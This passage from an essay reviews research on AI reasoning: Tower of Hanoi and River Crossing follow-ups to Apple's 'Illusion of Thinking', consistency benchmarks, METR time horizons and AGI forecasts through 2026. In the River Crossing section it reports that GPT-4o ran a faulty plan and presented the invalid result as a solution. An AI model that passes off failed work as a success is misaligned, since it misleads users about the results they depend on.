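Voting works only if the model does not keep making the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced such repeated errors by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around one time in ten, while shorter ones were wrong about one time in a thousand, because a long reply usually meant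 the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Voting on whole solutions would not have worked, because two long answers seldom match move for move. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over complete answers barely extended the length of task their models could handle.

The experiment is strong evidence that the number of disks does not itself make a Hanoi move harder for a language model. The collapse came from asking for the entire solution at once. But MAKER's designers supplied the strategy, divided the task into single moves and wrote the program that keeps track of the disks. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight, and they leave open whether important problems can always be divided in this way.

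### Shorter requests that did not help

Two other teams also divided the Tower of Hanoi into smaller requests, and their models still failed at about eight disks or earlier. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They tested three to ten disks, with ten trials for each number. The model succeeded less often as disks were added, and it failed consistently from about eight disks. Once the puzzle was too large for the model, it also used fewer tokens per request on average, although it no longer had to write a long list of moves. This weakens the idea that models cut their reasoning short only because the full answer would be tedious to write.

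When the same team had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simulated puzzle in which they moved one disk at a time. The simulator blocked illegal moves and reported each new position, and the model could see all its earlier moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without reasoning, collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They fell into loops, and at eight disks, when they returned to an earlier position, they continued the same way as before about 40% of the time.

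Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. As the puzzle grew, the choices became less like either. The models were neither following the solution nor exploring, and Su and colleagues conclude that the apparent reasoning is largely the repetition of likely patterns. This is the follow-up result most favourable to Apple's interpretation, but the team ran each condition only once and did not test any reasoning models in the simulator. They only suggest that reasoning models might behave similarly.

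Two differences in the prompts may explain why these models failed while MAKER made a million correct moves. MAKER supplied a strategy together with the previous move, so the model only had to apply a rule. In the stepwise test, Gemini had to work out from a half-finished position which moves led to the goal, which is harder than continuing a familiar sequence from the start. The simulator showed models their full history, including any loops, and it was used with standard models, which Sinha and colleagues found would copy their own mistakes. The experiments suggest that models of 2025 could apply a simple Hanoi rule at any size, but could not reliably work out the next move from an arbitrary position in a large puzzle. None of these studies tested the two differences separately, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

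### River Crossing and the use of tools

On River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got a very different result from Apple's. They used only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people, and ran each puzzle ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any puzzle in which the boat held two or four. It reliably solved the 100-pair puzzle, in up to 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

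Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute Apple's poor results to unsolvable puzzles, but that does not explain the earlier failures at three pairs with a two-person boat. Gemini easily handled puzzles with a two-person boat, so those failures were probably due to a weakness of the models Apple tested rather than of reasoning models in general.

The 100-pair result is also less impressive than it sounds. A boat for four holds two pairs, so one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The solver only needs to find this pattern once and repeat it. With five pairs and a boat for three, that pattern fails and very few sequences of moves work. Gemini could repeat a simple pattern for nearly 200 moves but had trouble with a much shorter puzzle that required search. This supports Apple's warning against ranking puzzles by solution length, and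 it is hard to explain if per-step accuracy is the same for all puzzles.

Khan and colleagues used River Crossing to argue that the collapse reflects a lack of tools. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some attempts it declared the puzzle logically impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved that puzzle and also one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o, a standard model, also solved the five-pair puzzle with Python, usually by the same method as o4-mini, a program that searches through all possible positions. But on the 20-pair puzzle, GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but tested it in a simulation, found that it failed and switched to a method that moved people in pairs.

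The contrast between the two models is the most useful part of this work because it shows that access to tools does not fully account for success. Both could run code, but only the reasoning model used it to check its own plan. Khan and colleagues describe the 20-pair puzzle as far beyond the point of collapse, but Gemini's results suggest that its four-person boat makes it easier than the five-pair puzzle. They also report a few transcripts rather than success rates. The five-pair result supports using tools in practice, since it shows that a model can make up for weak search by writing a search program. It also confirms that the model could not do the search unaided, which is what Apple had set out to measure.

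### Consistency on simple questions

Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay defined reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A correct final answer does not prove that the steps were sound. One indirect check is to repeat the question or alter it slightly, because a model with a sound method should still answer correctly.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a test of this kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers ran 18 models several times and compared two scores. The more lenient score, family pass@4,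 gives credit for at least one success in four attempts. The stricter score gives credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated runs and across the variants.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best strict score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal's summary that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time is misleading, because that figure counts whole families the model failed to answer consistently, not single questions it got wrong.

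Much of the gap again follows from p^T. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Because the best models could solve every family at least once, their failures look more like unreliability than missing ability. This favours the compounding-error account, but only in a general way, because the exam uses single questions and does not measure whether errors become more frequent over a long task.

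The exam also overstates how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Only 32 of the 544 prompts test manipulating symbols strictly by rule, the skill closest to Apple's puzzles.

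## Test-time compute and AGI forecasts, from the paper to December 2026

"The Illusion of Thinking" does not make a forecast, although many readers treated the accuracy collapse it reports as one. In their conclusion, Shojaee and colleagues write that the shrinking reasoning traces suggest "an inherent compute scaling limit" in reasoning models. Elsewhere they describe it as a limit of "current reasoning models". Their main text gives no date for AGI and does not discuss catastrophic risk.

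### From shorter traces to distant AGI

Some readers of "The Illusion of Thinking" argued that longer reasoning stops helping on hard problems, so reasoning models will stop improving and AGI is therefore far off. Marcus made the first part of this argument in June 2025, when he called the results "bad news" for anyone hoping that test-time compute would make up for the disappointing gains from larger training runs.

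The experiments do not establish that longer reasoning stops helping. They measured how many tokens the models used before stopping on their own, and that number fell near the point where accuracy collapsed. To show that extra tokens were useless, the researchers would have had to make the models reason for longer and find no gain. They did give the models extra attempts, which failed on the largest puzzles, but a new attempt can't build on earlier work the way a longer trace can.

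Even if one model gains nothing from more tokens, its successor may, because training affects how long a model reasons and how well it uses that time. Progress would plateau only if training could not change this and developers had no other way to improve their models. Sinha and colleagues found an eighteenfold spread among 2025 models, which is evidence against a fixed limit.

A plateau in reasoning models would delay AGI only if AGI needs the ability that stalled and nothing else can supply it. A model that cannot write out 1,023 moves can still run a program that does. Researchers might also replace today's designs with better ones, possibly with help from current models.

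### Why generality matters to timelines

The paper mattered to forecasters because they already disagreed about how general language models are. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that further scaling could plausibly produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, thought language models only match new problems to ones they have seen, and so would never do that job.

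*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from the same year, explains why this dispute matters for AGI timelines. It defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations, and asks whether models lack it and whether scaling or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, stores its results and calls it repeatedly) would fix that. If models lack it and neither would help, the essay argues, dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. If models have no such limit, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much more plausible.

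The essay's main evidence against generality included models' poor results on Blocks World, one of the four puzzles Apple later used. Their scores fell to almost nothing when researchers disguised the words. The writer later added that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both versions, and that this should make readers significantly more inclined to think language models can reason generally.

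Even if language models lack an ability needed for AGI, the wait may not be long. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a smaller system with the missing ability might become powerful sooner than the scaling trend predicts. Another expected language models to search for better algorithms and so help build their own replacement. Doubts about generality therefore push the average forecast date later and widen the range of possible dates.

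### The predictions of June 2025

Marcus called the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI "truly remote". He expected language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade, but thought anyone who saw them as a direct route to a transformative AGI was "kidding themselves". A few days later he endorsed a software engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems". He cited LiveCodeBench Pro, a new coding test where the models scored zero on the hardest problems.

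The remark about solved problems is the easiest of these to test. The statement about AGI is harder to test because Marcus gave no date and it is unclear whether "models like Claude or o3" includes their successors.

Lawrence Chan, the METR researcher who had rerun the Hanoi test, thought a claim of fundamental limits needed either a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend. He pointed to METR's measurements, which showed models completing longer and longer tasks. He said he would change his mind if models' reliability stopped improving far below human level.

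### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It gives models a large set of software and research tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives a model's chance of success at a task that takes a human time t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would.

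The figures below for the 2025 models o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025). Those for the Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
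| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The horizon grew about eightfold in ten months. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and the newest models solve nearly all of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is more than three times o3's horizon. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the best model would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

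The trend is more robust than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reports that tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a horizon can grow quickly through that range without much real progress. That does not explain the growth in the table, where every horizon is longer than 30 minutes.

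A model with a long horizon can still fail often on short tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, which makes b about 0.8. It would therefore fail about one in eight tasks that take 14 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Marcus cares most about high reliability, where the measure is least informative. To estimate a 99% horizon, METR (2026) would need about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

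### Benchmarks and open problems

Progress was even faster on tests designed to resist memorisation. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

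| Test | Earlier best or leading score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

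The early ARC scores come from Chollet and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, and the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation verified the November scores. QbitAI (2026) reported the later FrontierMath score in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These tests have known answers, so they cannot fully settle whether models solve only "already solved problems", but open problems in mathematics can. De Toffoli and Duede list the year's results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. OpenAI followed in September with a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October with solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

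On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It places all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, on a single line. As Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts, the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community has verified it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

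The remark Marcus endorsed is therefore false of the 2026 models, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it hard for a sceptic to say that AI happened to find a famous problem that suited it. Yudkowsky adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

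Other forecasters also expected too little progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

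### Training, test-time compute and scaffolding

These results refute a general plateau, but they do not show that longer reasoning alone produced the gains, because the models had also received more training and many used tools. In a rare direct comparison on ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score rose from 70.3% to 100% when the test setup changed.

The Riemann proof combined all of these. Even at ten tokens a line, it would fill about 174 million tokens, more than 2,700 times the limit in Apple's experiments, so it could not fit in a single answer. The work also had an exact checker, which Apple's models lacked while they wrote their move lists. In this respect it resembles MAKER, which solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi one checked step at a time, but nobody could supply the strategy for the Riemann proof in advance. The proof shows that AI systems can use enormous amounts of test-time compute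 when they can divide the work and detect their mistakes.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the improvement in the models themselves, since it works best in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that developers had scaled it up greatly without any very large jump in ability. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 revision, links the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than they do.

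Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning gives models any new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Shojaee and colleagues summarise the result as showing that reasoning models and standard models converge on the same pass@k, the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A standard model with a 1% chance per attempt reaches 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. On this view, training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

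The result is a weaker argument for a plateau than it first appears. A model allowed many attempts can succeed by luck. On the AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Random guessing is very unlikely to produce a correct long list of moves, and in Apple's own experiments on medium-sized puzzles, reasoning models kept their advantage at equal token budgets.

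The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more likely also loses its practical meaning on long tasks. Suppose a task requires 1,000 correct steps in a row. A model with 95% accuracy per step would need about 2 × 10^22 attempts on average, while one with 99.9% would need about three. Training that raised accuracy from 95% to 99.9% would make a practically impossible task routine, even though it would add no new ability in the strict sense.

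### Tasks that are harder to check

The critics have better evidence from work that no program can grade. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in two of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. On other tasks METR still found exponential improvement. At Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the organisation's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

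OpenAI found similar unevenness among its own researchers' tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
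| Writing inference and serving code | – | 25% |

Success here falls more slowly with length than compounding errors would predict. If errors compounded, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would become 21%, but the estimate is 35%. On Apple's puzzles, success fell much faster than compounding would predict. Length is evidently a poor guide to how hard a task is for the agents, and the gap between monitoring and serving code suggests that the kind of work matters at least as much.

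Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam infers the METR horizons from Epoch's general capability index, and because some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. But it is plausible that the METR horizons are longer than the companies' own. METR warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, since its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length require collaboration.

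### The critics' best reply

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but he denied that AI had done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician with expertise in AI, had guided the models for months. If AGI had arrived, he argued, the work would not have needed such a guide. This argument about AGI is sound, but in making it Marcus concedes that models can help solve open problems.

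De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, which a text this long does not. That matters to mathematicians, but a proof can be valid and new even if people can't understand it, so the objection has little bearing on whether models generalize.

The best case for Marcus's older argument is that reinforcement learning has widened the range of problems familiar to models without removing their weakness outside that range. Models excel where developers can generate and check large numbers of practice problems, and lag elsewhere. Kambhampati's view in 2026, that reasoning models sit between reasoning and pattern matching, also fits this unevenness. But if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as familiar, critics need to say in advance what would count as unfamiliar, because otherwise their theory can explain any result.

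Shojaee and colleagues have less to revise. They wrote about "current reasoning models", and the models of early 2025 did collapse on their puzzles. Their suggestion that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" has held up less well, because developers reached the results of 2026 largely by extending those approaches.

Whether AGI is remote remains open. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

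AI may also be shortening the time needed to develop whatever current models lack. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these findings well. If the estimate is right, even a real gap in what language models can do would be a weak reason to expect a long delay.
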